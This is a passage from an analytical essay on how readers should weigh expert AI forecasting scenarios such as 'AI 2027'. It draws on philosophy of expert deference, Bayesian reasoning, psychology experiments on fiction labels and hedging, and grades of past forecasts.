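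The credentials on the *AI 2027* website also support different kinds of deference. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI may have given him information that outsiders lacked, though such information soon goes out of date. His earlier predictions and Lifland's forecasting results are meant to show good judgement. A reader who accepts that they are well informed, but not that they have good judgement, should rely on them for facts and draw her own conclusions.

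Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to excellent advisers. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He also points out that people can't be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers.

### Whether an expert's belief should replace a reader's reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger kind of deference. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that on Zagzebski's view an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons. Drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light even when they know they are late, without weighing their hurry against the law. Similarly, someone who accepts an expert's authority should adopt the expert's belief without weighing it against her own evidence.

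The main argument for deferring comes from Joseph Raz, who points out that if an expert is right more often than you are, overruling her returns you to your own higher rate of error. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments with coloured lights. When a green light has flashed 75 percent of the time, people tend to predict green 75 percent of the time, which makes them right in only about 62.5 percent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats predict green every time and are right in 75 percent of cases.

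Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats without giving up their own reasons, by treating the expert's word as strong enough to outweigh those reasons. They could do even better by following the expert except when they know she is wrong. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may reject a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills an hour, because he trusts his own belief about pills more than he trusts the doctor. But to notice that the order is absurd, the patient has to compare it with what he already knows, and Lackey argues that under Zagzebski's view he may not do this.

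Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and add their testimony to their other evidence, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides. An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's word. The specialist may know that the diagnosis is right, but she shouldn't simply announce it, because she can't explain it to him.

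Zagzebski's view still has some merit. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that most people are worse than experts at assessing evidence and tend to be overconfident, so they may do better in practice by ignoring their own judgement than by trying to give it a small weight. He thinks this is most plausible when nearly all experts agree, or when someone lacks the training to understand the evidence at all.

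Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Michael Huemer recommends suspending judgement on such questions, since a layperson is unlikely to settle what experts could not. This is good advice against being confident in either direction, but a company deciding how much to spend on security still needs a rough probability. Lackey's model suits scenarios better than Zagzebski's, which relies on Raz's argument. That argument applies only where people already know that the expert is right more often than they are, and nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGI. Lackey's model also leaves readers better prepared for a failed forecast. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, a reader who followed the argument for that date can see which step failed, while one who accepted it purely on authority has no reasoning to check.

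Officials have a further reason to treat scenario writers as advisers. Ward (2016) argues in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* that experts should have only a weak kind of epistemic authority wherever people must be able to justify publicly why they rely on them. A minister who restricted AI research would have to give citizens better reasons than her own trust in Kokotajlo.

### How much a scenario's publication should count

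A reader who treats an expert's opinion as one piece of evidence among others needs a way to decide how much it counts. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the statistical literature, describes the usual method. The listener treats the expert's probability, which sums up what she knows, as new data. He then asks how likely she was to state that probability if the event is going to happen, and how likely if it isn't.

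In a third invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that experts have published a scenario in which it does. If she thinks experts are twice as likely to publish such a scenario when AGI really is that close, perhaps because researchers would already be seeing better results, her odds become 2 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 18 percent. If she thinks they are equally likely to publish it either way, she should stay at 10 percent. She could reach 50 percent only if she thought they were nine times as likely to publish it when AGI is that close.

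Readers can easily overestimate how strongly a scenario supports its forecast, because the people who write scenarios are not a random sample of experts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then, and 50 do if it isn't. A reader who starts at 10 percent and learns that a randomly chosen researcher expects AGI by 2030 should move to 18 percent, since that answer is twice as likely if AGI is coming by then. But a scenario needs only a few willing authors, and those who expect AGI soon have the most reason to spend a year writing one. With at least 50 such researchers in either case, a scenario would probably appear anyway, so its existence should hardly change the reader's estimate.

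Dramatic scenarios also get more attention. A story in which AI improves slowly and offices buy better software may be just as well informed as *AI 2027*, but few people would share it. Journalists covering an alarming forecast similarly look for critics who firmly reject it.

A reader can avoid part of this problem by deciding whom to trust before she knows what they think. If she had picked out Kokotajlo in 2021 and resolved to follow his later forecasts, the fame of *AI 2027* would matter less. But forecasters usually get noticed because they have already been right about something. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). So before trusting a successful forecaster, a reader should ask how many other people made forecasts.

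None of this counts against the scenario's arguments, which are as good or bad as they would have been if nobody had read them.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In the newspaper column about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Ali Farhadi, the head of an AI research institute, disagreed about whether the forecast was well founded. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

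Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can watch how she handles criticism. If she answers every objection and her opponent leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters give them too. A scenario alone doesn't provide this evidence because it contains no exchange with critics, so readers have to look at how its authors responded to critics afterwards. The *AI 2027* group at least made this easier by inviting bets and rival scenarios.

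Interests can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, companies may attract investors if people believe AGI is near, and groups that warn about it may attract donors. Researchers whose work depends on slower progress have something to lose if AGI is near. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased or may not share their listeners' goals. Comparing the experts' interests won't help much in deciding whom to believe then, although an expert who bets her own money on a forecast has a reason to be accurate.

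Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence laypeople have. They can check some of it without being experts themselves, because some questions become easy to answer with time. In 2000, only experts could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Likewise, by the autumn of 2025 anyone could check the benchmark forecast against the actual scores. But success in forecasting test scores would be little evidence that the authors understand Chinese espionage or the goals of a future AI.

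*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves, but it proposes giving up the problem of choosing which expert to trust. Goldman's tests do seem too weak to identify the right expert in a dispute about AGI. They can still give a reader grounds for trusting one side slightly more, which is enough for her to adjust her credence.

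### When several authors count as one

Several people signed *AI 2027*, but their agreement is not necessarily stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If expert X believes a claim, the strength of that evidence depends on the chance that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When expert Y agrees, the listener multiplies by a second ratio: the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree if it were false. If Y always agrees with X, this second ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing 80 percent of the time whether or not X is right, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1.

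How far a reader should defer to two forecasters who agree can depend heavily on whether they used separate evidence. Suppose the reader and both forecasters started at 10 percent for some claim, and each forecaster then found evidence that raised her estimate to 40 percent. Each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. If the two found separate evidence, and the reader trusts how they weighed it, the reader should multiply the odds by six twice, which gives 80 percent. If both forecasters read the same report, the reader should stop at 40 percent.

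In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Worsnip reports a different reply from Lackey, who thinks experts are almost never completely dependent on one another, because they check each other's work before repeating it.

*AI 2027* has several authors, but they did not arrive at its date independently. One of them has explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that the others joined because they found 2027 plausible enough. Their names are therefore evidence that several informed people didn't think the date absurd.

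This makes a small difference to the third invented example, in which the reader had moved from 10 to 18 percent. Suppose a co-author had a 90 percent chance of signing if AGI was coming by 2030 and an 80 percent chance if it wasn't. The signature then multiplies the reader's odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, from 2:9 to 1:4, and she moves from 18 to 20 percent.

Separate groups of authors can also rely on the same sources. Goldman notes that people in the same field often take their views from the same few colleagues, even if they have never influenced one another directly. He adds that a rumour becomes no more credible when a second and third person repeat it. Someone who comes across the 2027 date on the website, in a podcast and in a newspaper column has probably encountered the same forecast three times.

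### Which expertise counts

*AI 2027* deals with computer chips, AI research, Chinese espionage, American politics and biological weapons, and no one is an expert on all of these. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts claim authority outside their own field. Satta, writing about expert witnesses, argues that trespassing gives some reason to doubt an expert's testimony, partly because it may mean that no qualified expert was willing to give it. This suspicion is less convincing for scenarios, because someone has to combine the different subjects to consider how they affect one another.

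Readers can deal with the problem by deferring on some steps and not others. In the five-step story, suppose a reader trusts the forecaster about AI but has learned from security specialists that the theft has a 20 percent chance of happening, not 70. The chance of the whole path then falls from 17 percent to about 5 percent (0.7⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.048). One unlikely step makes the whole story very unlikely, however much its authors know about the other four.

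It is also unclear what makes someone an expert on the future of AI. Worsnip contrasts two ideas of expertise. Experts may be the people society treats as authorities, such as professors and heads of institutes, who are easy to find but not always reliable. Or they may be the people who are reliably right, who deserve trust but are hard to identify. Farhadi holds the more conventional post, while *AI 2027* appeals mainly to its authors' forecasting records. A good record on questions settled within months is relevant to forecasting AGI, but it doesn't show that the same skill works over several years.

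Worsnip also separates expertise about facts from expertise about values. An economist may know which policy would increase national income the most without special insight into whether that should be the goal. Likewise, readers could defer to Kokotajlo about how soon superintelligence might arrive and still decide for themselves whether delaying it, as *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends, is worthwhile.

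### When reader and author disagree about who the experts are

Sometimes a reader and a scenario's writers disagree about who the experts are. A reader who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI may see the researchers who share her doubts as the real experts. *AI 2027* may rely on people who expected rapid progress and, in its view, have been right so far. Each side chooses its experts partly by their answers to the disputed question, so neither can appeal to them without assuming what it wants to prove.

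Elga discusses a similar case in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and many related matters, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann considers Beth intelligent and honest but thinks she is wrong about most of the related matters, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga argues that if Ann set aside everything in dispute to judge Beth's reliability, too little of her outlook would remain for there to be a fact about what she thought of Beth. Ann then couldn't use the rules of deference to decide how far to move toward Beth's view.

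Elga denies that this allows people to listen only to those who already agree with them, since Ann should still consider Beth's arguments with an open mind. Ann might also have to give Beth's opinion considerable weight if they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, but Elga thinks few disagreements on hotly disputed matters are so limited.

Lackey is more hopeful, because laypeople can judge how clearly an adviser explains things and how openly she deals with objections, even when they can't tell who is right. Openness to objections is a useful sign, but clarity is less useful for judging scenarios. Good prose isn't evidence that AGI is near, and the *AI 2027* group had a popular blogger rewrite its drafts.

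A sceptical reader can still accept facts the authors have collected without accepting their conclusions. She can also defer to a conditional forecast even if she thinks its condition is unlikely. Suppose she gives AI only a 15 percent chance of progressing as fast as in the story, but accepts the authors' view that a theft would then be likely, say 60 percent. She should give a theft at least a 9 percent chance (0.15 × 0.6).

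She can also test her own scepticism. Elga considers two friends who calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $28 and the other $280. The friend who got $28 can reasonably trust her answer, because when someone else's figure seems crazy to her, that person has usually made the mistake. But she should be much less sure if she knew that such figures had been right about half the time. Similarly, someone who finds AGI by 2030 absurd can ask how often earlier predictions about AI seemed absurd to her and then came true.

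A reader and the authors can also agree in advance on what would count as evidence. The benchmark forecast works well for this, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who expects it in 2027 can both look up the same score.

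## Experiments on fiction labels and hedged claims

Psychologists have tested whether people treat invented details as invented and give hedged claims less weight than plain ones, as a careful reader of a scenario would. They have mostly used short texts about settled facts or general beliefs. None of the experiments below used a forecasting scenario, so they are only indirect evidence about *AI 2027*. They do suggest that authors shouldn't count on a label at the top of a text to control what people take from it.

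### Whether people believe what they read in fiction

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students fictional stories containing weak and unsupported claims. Some read a story set at their own school, and others read one set at another school. The researchers expected students to think hard enough to reject the claims only if they knew the setting, and the results matched this prediction. The story set at another school influenced students' beliefs, even about blatantly false claims, while the one set at their own school did not.

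*Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three exact replications of these experiments. Students were again more inclined to accept claims they had read in the characters' conversations, but this time it made no difference which school the story was about. The main finding therefore looks solid, but the explanation for it does not. The replications give no reason to assume that people automatically read more critically about places they know, or that employees of AI companies would therefore be hard to mislead about AI companies.

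These experiments used only fiction, so they can't show whether students would have believed the claims more readily in a newspaper.

### The same murder as news, fiction or a dream

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, directly compared fact and fiction labels on the same story. The story was a true account, taken from a bestselling book, of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some students read that it came from an Ohio newspaper. Others read that it was a short story from a fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then answered questions about things the story implies but doesn't state, such as how often people are stabbed to death and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised.

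The label made no significant difference to students' beliefs overall in any of the three experiments, which had 97, 69 and 274 students. In the third, some students read that the murder was a physician's dream, reported at a conference on dream interpretation. Their beliefs were still about as consistent with the story as those of students who thought they were reading news.

One possible reason is that many students forgot the label. In the third experiment, about a third of the students answered wrongly when asked whether the events had really happened, although the label appeared on every page. The most common mistake was taking fiction for fact. Green and Brock suggest that vivid details may have made the story feel like a memory of something real, or that some students thought they were being asked for their own opinion.

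The results were mixed among students who remembered the label correctly. In the second experiment, those who thought the story was news were more influenced by it on two subjects, psychiatric patients and whether crime pays. In the first experiment, the only difference went the other way, and those who thought the story was fiction considered violence more common. A label may have some effect on people who remember it, but these groups were too small to be sure.

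Green and Brock made the label harder to miss in their fourth experiment, with 258 students. Before reading, students circled whether their text was fact or fiction, and then saw the right answer. They read a different story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg and can't bring themselves to kill each other. Nearly all the students remembered the label this time, but the label still made no difference. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, students who read the story averaged 4.75, and those who didn't averaged 4.50.

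The fourth experiment is the best designed, because it made sure that students understood the label and included people who had not read the story. The first three had no such comparison group, so they can show that the label made little difference but not how much the story itself changed anyone's beliefs. But the fourth experiment measured beliefs such as "A person should lay down their life for their best friend", and whether someone should agree with that doesn't depend on whether the boy existed. A label is more important to a reader of *AI 2027* who is wondering whether Chinese agents will steal a model, because that reader needs to know whether the authors meant the theft as a forecast.

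Green and Brock were mainly interested in what they call transportation, or being absorbed in a story. Students who reported being more absorbed tended to hold beliefs closer to the story's, whatever its label. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked students to go back and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed students circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed about 11. In the fourth experiment, some students had to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old while reading, which made them less absorbed and slightly less influenced by the story. They averaged 4.65 on the scale of values, compared with 4.86 for students who read normally.

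So how students read the story mattered more than whether they thought it was fact or fiction. This may be a point in favour of the boxes and footnotes in *AI 2027*, at least for people who don't skip them. A reader who keeps stopping to read a note about capital spending is probably less absorbed in the plot, and so more likely to notice an implausible step.

Other evidence on labels is mixed. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told 1,742 people online that a short story was based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in how they read it. The sample was much larger, but people can read two texts the same way and still believe one more than the other. *Amazing but true*, a study of how truth labels affect enjoyment, found signs that readers rely more on factual stories when they revise their picture of the world, so labels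 may sometimes matter.

### Whether warnings help

A fiction label is not a warning that anything in the text is false. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) told students outright that the stories contained errors. The errors were about fairly well-known facts, and the researchers wanted to know how many of them students would later repeat on a knowledge test.

In the first experiment, warning students that fiction can contain errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Marsh and Fazio then tested whether students were too busy following the story to check it. They warned everyone and gave some students stories written for twelve-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for checking, but these students repeated just as many errors. Only the third method, having students press a key whenever they noticed an error, reduced the number they repeated,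 though they still repeated some. Dreyer (2013), who summarised the study for a blog about the psychology of fiction, reports that students repeated about 5 percent of the errors even after noticing them.

People seem able to check a story for errors but don't do it unless something keeps reminding them. A disclaimer in a foreword is much like the warning that failed, since readers see it only once, before a long story. The words "we imagine" in *AI 2027* are a more promising warning because they appear right beside the detail they apply to, the 25 servers. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) supports making warnings specific. When people read information that turned out to be wrong, a detailed warning about how such information continues to affect reasoning reduced its influence more than a general reminder that facts are not always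 checked.

Specific warnings can also go wrong. *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) found that highlighting the information students needed to evaluate in a story made them more likely to repeat its errors later. The researchers concluded that the difficulty is getting people to check at all, not showing them where to look. Scenario writers would therefore do better to write "we made this number up" than to put the number in bold.

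Readers of a scenario are also worse placed than these students, who could have checked many of the errors against what they already knew.

### A story introduced as a lie

People see fiction as less trustworthy than news, at least when asked directly, so the small effect of a fiction label probably has some other explanation. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Maleckar (2012) asked 135 students what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a fake story, meaning an untrue story that its author has presented as true. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the students gave news 4.2, fiction 2.7 and fakes 1.7. They expected fiction to be the most entertaining and absorbing.

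Appel and Maleckar then ran an experiment with 186 volunteers from a British online panel. They used a shortened version of the mall murder, just under a thousand words long, and introduced it as news, fiction or a fake. A comparison group read an unrelated story by the same author. Everyone then answered questions, on a seven-point scale, about how dangerous they thought psychiatric patients were.

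| What people read | Number of people | Average belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 |
| Murder, introduced as a fake | 40 | 4.46 |
| Murder, introduced as news | 36 | 4.79 |
| Murder, introduced as fiction | 40 | 4.94 |

People who had just read that the murder was a lie still thought psychiatric patients were more dangerous than the comparison group did. The fake version raised perceived danger by 0.56 points, compared with 1.04 for the fiction version. The news version's effect did not differ reliably from either.

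Appel and Maleckar also found that people were less absorbed in the story when they thought it was a fake, which seems to explain why it influenced them less than the fiction did. The difference between news and the fake appeared only among people who said they enjoyed thinking hard. Readers who work through a long scenario with research supplements may well be such people, so they may pay more attention to its labels than the average volunteer did.

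The researchers used only one story, about a shocking crime. It is one of the more absorbing texts psychologists have used for this purpose, so labels might have more effect with a duller story. Neither experiment followed people over time. Appel and Richter (2007) studied whether belief changes caused by fiction last, and Appel and Maleckar cite their work as evidence that these changes may even grow. That would be a serious problem for disclaimers if people forget where they read something sooner than what it said.

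### Whether these readers are making a mistake

The experiments measure what people believe after reading a story, not whether those beliefs are justified. Stokke argued that when a statement appears in a work of fiction, readers lose the usual justification for believing it. He could accept every result above and say that many readers believe things without justification. The students who repeated a story's errors after a warning are a clear example.

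The mall murder story is a less clear case. The story contains no claim that psychiatric patients are dangerous in general. Readers drew that conclusion themselves, and if the story only reminded them of something they already had reason to think, they were right to ignore the fiction label.

A more likely explanation is that readers of the news version were also mistaken. One real murder is almost no evidence of how often psychiatric patients kill people in a country of several hundred million, so readers who thought the story was news had hardly more reason to change their minds than those who thought it was fiction. Yet both groups ended up about a point above the comparison group. On this view, the label made no difference because people generalize too much from a single vivid case, whether or not it happened. Readers could do the same with the theft in *AI 2027*.

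### What a hedge does for a speaker's reputation

In *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation* (2019), Collins and Hahn tested McCready's idea that hedging protects the reputation of a speaker who turns out to be wrong.

In the first four experiments, American volunteers read about someone who ought to be reliable, such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and rated that person's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read an unlikely claim from the same person and rated them again. Michael's claim was that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some volunteers read the claim on its own, while others read it with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think" at the start. Across the four experiments, about 220 people read plain claims and about 220 read hedged ones.

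The speakers' ratings fell by about the same amount in both cases, even though the volunteers understood that the hedged claims were weaker. When Collins and Hahn asked them in the third experiment how strong the claims were, they gave the plain ones 7.7 out of 10 and those with "I suspect" 4.9.

The last two experiments each had about 200 people and used a larger set of claims. A comparison group rated the speakers without reading any claim. In the fifth experiment, nobody learned whether the claims were true. In the sixth, people who had read a claim also read that it had turned out to be wrong.

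| What the speaker said | Reliability out of 100, truth unknown | Reliability out of 100, claim proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 74 | 77 |
| Plain claim | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that..." | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think..." | 49 | 30 |

When the truth was unknown, hedging made no difference. When the claim proved wrong, speakers who had said "I might be wrong" did about 5 points better than those who had made a plain claim. This difference is small next to the 52 points that speakers lost for a plain false claim, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Collins and Hahn treat it as a hint that this type of hedge may protect speakers slightly more than "I suspect", but conclude that they found no clear evidence of protection overall.

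### Why people distrust a surprising speaker

A simple calculation shows why it can be reasonable to rate Michael lower before anyone has checked his claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Michael is a reliable nurse, who would always be right about Valium. If he is unreliable, he is as likely to recommend it as not. The listener also thinks the claim has only a 5 percent chance of being true.

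A reliable Michael would recommend Valium only if it worked, so the chance that he is reliable and recommends it is 4 percent (0.8 × 0.05). The chance that he is unreliable and recommends it is 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5). His recommendation therefore lowers the chance that he is reliable from 80 percent to 4 in 14, or about 29 percent. But the listener should still raise the probability that Valium works from 5 percent to about 32 percent ((0.04 + 0.1 × 0.05) ÷ 0.14).

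A surprising forecast from respected people can have the same two effects on a reader. Someone who thought AGI by 2030 very unlikely may read *AI 2027*, think less of its authors and still find the idea more credible than before. If she reports only her lower opinion of them, the authors may wrongly conclude that they didn't persuade her at all.

This way of judging speakers is risky when people use it repeatedly. Collins and Hahn explain that someone who trusts sources less for saying unexpected things, and then discounts what those sources say, can end up confirming what she already believed. Tracking which claims come true is safer, since over time it leads to an accurate view of who is reliable, but the outcome of a forecast about superintelligence may not be known for years.

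The calculation also helps to explain why the hedge made so little difference. A good nurse would not even suspect that Valium is one of the best remedies for a cough, so saying he only suspects it doesn't make Michael look much better informed. A forecaster who writes "we suspect" before a claim that her readers consider ridiculous has the same problem. Explaining why she suspects it would probably help her reputation more. None of the speakers in these experiments gave reasons, and Collins and Hahn think that supporting evidence might reduce the damage.

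### What these results leave open about hedging

Collins and Hahn tested only unlikely claims. They suggest that hedging might help more if a speaker predicted something plausible and it didn't happen, as when a sports journalist tips a horse with an excellent record and it loses. They also doubt that people would think much less of the journalist, even without a hedge.

Their volunteers were also judging reliability, whose definition in the fifth and sixth experiments included "whether they tend to say the truth". A false claim counts against someone on that measure even if she hedged it honestly. Van Elswyk's account is about what speakers have to answer for, so it predicts that a hedge reduces blame, which the experiments didn't measure. A patient could consistently think that Michael knows little about coughs and that he wasn't at fault, because he had said he might be wrong.

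Collins and Hahn cite earlier studies with conflicting evidence on whether experts lose trust by admitting uncertainty. In one, hedging made a source seem more credible. Another suggests that people expect experts to sound certain, so hedging could harm an expert's reputation. Collins and Hahn used only speakers who seemed knowledgeable, so a large harm of this kind would have lowered the speakers' ratings after hedges, but they found no such drop.

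The wording of a hedge can affect how people judge a forecast, apart from the probability it conveys. Collins and Hahn describe a 1988 experiment by Karl Teigen in which one expert said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain" that it would. People thought the first expert had a lower probability in mind, but when they learned that oil had reached $20, they judged the first expert to have been more right.

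"Possible" directs readers' attention to the chance that an event will happen, while "not quite certain" directs it to the chance that it won't. So writers who call their story "one plausible path" may get more credit if it comes true than writers who thought it more likely but wrote "this is far from certain". Choosing forecasters by this kind of credit would be a mistake, because it rewards the one who gave the event the lower probability.

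### An experiment on a whole scenario

A direct test would give people the same scenario framed in different ways and compare their responses. The researchers would need a new scenario, since many people already have opinions about *AI 2027*. It should cover only the next six months, so that the researchers can still contact their volunteers when the outcome is known. It should also have a foreword, boxes and notes, and run to several thousand words, because the single sentences and short stories used in earlier experiments give readers little time to forget a disclaimer.

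Before anyone reads the scenario, the forecasters who wrote it would record how likely they think its main events are. Suppose they put the chance that a leading AI model is stolen within the six months at 20 percent. The researchers would then randomly assign each volunteer one of four versions of the scenario, differing only in a line at the top.

| Line at the top | What a careful reader could conclude from it about the authors' credence in the theft |
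|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so she has to judge from the rest of the text |
| "This is one plausible path." | That it is high enough for the authors to call the path plausible, whatever they mean by that |
| "We think there is a 20 percent chance of a theft like the one described here." | That it is 20 percent |
| "This is a short story. Its events are invented." | Nothing |

A fifth group would read an unrelated article of the same length. Without this group, the researchers could compare the frames but could not tell whether the scenario had changed anyone's mind.

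Everyone would say how likely they think three things are: the theft, an incidental detail such as the number of servers involved, and a conditional forecast, such as that a theft will follow if some company automates its research. If a fiction label works as authors hope, people who see it should rate the theft about as likely as the comparison group does. If they rate it as likely as people who saw no label do, Green and Brock's result extends to forecasts. Answers about the incidental detail would show whether people distinguish the scenario's serious claims from details added for the story.

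The volunteers would also estimate how likely the authors think the scenario is, which none of the earlier experiments measured. Only the group that saw the stated probability has a right answer, so a reader in that group who gives a different number has either misread the line or forgotten it. In the "one plausible path" group, the spread of answers would be more informative than the average. If some people say 5 percent and others 80, readers have learned very little from the phrase about what the authors believe.

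These two measurements would help separate deference from the effect of the story. Suppose the comparison group gives the theft a 10 percent chance, while people who know that the authors give it 20 percent give it 35 percent on average. Deference alone could have raised their estimate only to 20 percent. The authors' arguments probably don't explain the rest, because the authors know those arguments and still chose 20 percent. The most likely cause would be the story itself, since imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

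The groups would have to be much larger than in most of the earlier work. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, which is a small effect but one worth detecting. With groups of about 40, like Appel and Maleckar's, they could reliably detect only differences about three times that size. They should also ask people to identify the label before reading and again at the end, as Green and Brock learned to do, and repeat the questions about belief a few weeks later.

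After six months, the researchers would tell everyone what had happened. They should then ask separately whether the authors were wrong, whether people would trust their next forecast, and how much the authors would be to blame if a company had wasted money because of the scenario. A hedge might affect one of these answers and not the others. Including several events would help, since some would probably happen and others wouldn't. The researchers could then check whether authors who avoid blame for their misses by calling the scenario "one plausible path" still receive full credit for their hits.

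Even a clear result would not settle how much blame the authors deserve. If people blamed forecasters as harshly for a failed 20 percent forecast as for a failed plain prediction, that would be unfair, because the forecasters had said the event would probably not happen.

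## How AI scenarios and their authors' forecasts have fared

Of the four sample sentences from *AI 2027*, only the benchmark forecast has reached its date, and it was wrong. *AI 2027* forecast a best score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified in the summer of 2025. The actual best was 74.5 percent, up from 72 percent when the scenario came out. The theft forecast can't be checked until February 2027 or the impact claim until 2035, and no event could refute the best-guess sentence.

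Grading a whole scenario is harder because someone has to decide which sentences count as predictions and how accurate they must be to count as correct. People who decide differently can give the same scenario very different grades.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests mainly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that tells a story about each year from 2022 to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

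| What the essay describes | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay back the cost of training it | Right |
| By 2025, developers care less about bigger models and more about running them for longer, in teams | Largely right |
| AI assistants arrive in 2026 | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chip exports in 2024 | Right, but two years late |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
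| AI propaganda spreads, and political groups retreat to separate internets | Mostly wrong |
| Companies create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Wrong. They used mathematics, coding and web research |

The correct predictions are impressive because few people in 2021 expected chatbots to become a large business within two years. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at the existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Some of his incorrect predictions were too cautious. In the essay, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he puts the real number in the billions.

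*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The essay did better for 2022 (7 of 9 right) than for 2024 (7 of 16), as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the one before. The grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland. One of the 35 predictions, "The hype is building", would also be hard to get clearly wrong.

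In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summed up the essay with "He got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Readers are likely to remember the summary and forget the list. News about chip controls may remind them of the essay, but they won't see news about the separate internets it predicted, because nobody built them. If a story makes 100 claims, 40 of them come true, and a reader remembers 30 percent of the hits and 10 percent of the misses, she will recall 12 hits and 6 misses and conclude that the author was right two-thirds of the time.

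Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the essay's success should make her trust *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he said. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but describes more technological change, including an intelligence explosion, so he thought it might well be harder to get right.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each quantitative prediction by how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning the same speed and 0.5 meaning half the speed. They found that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed on average.

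Stretching a scenario's timeline to match the actual speed of progress gives new dates. In *AI 2027*, AI research takes off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65 percent of that speed, the 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the takeoff begins in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for that, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

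The results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than in the story. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the authors thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

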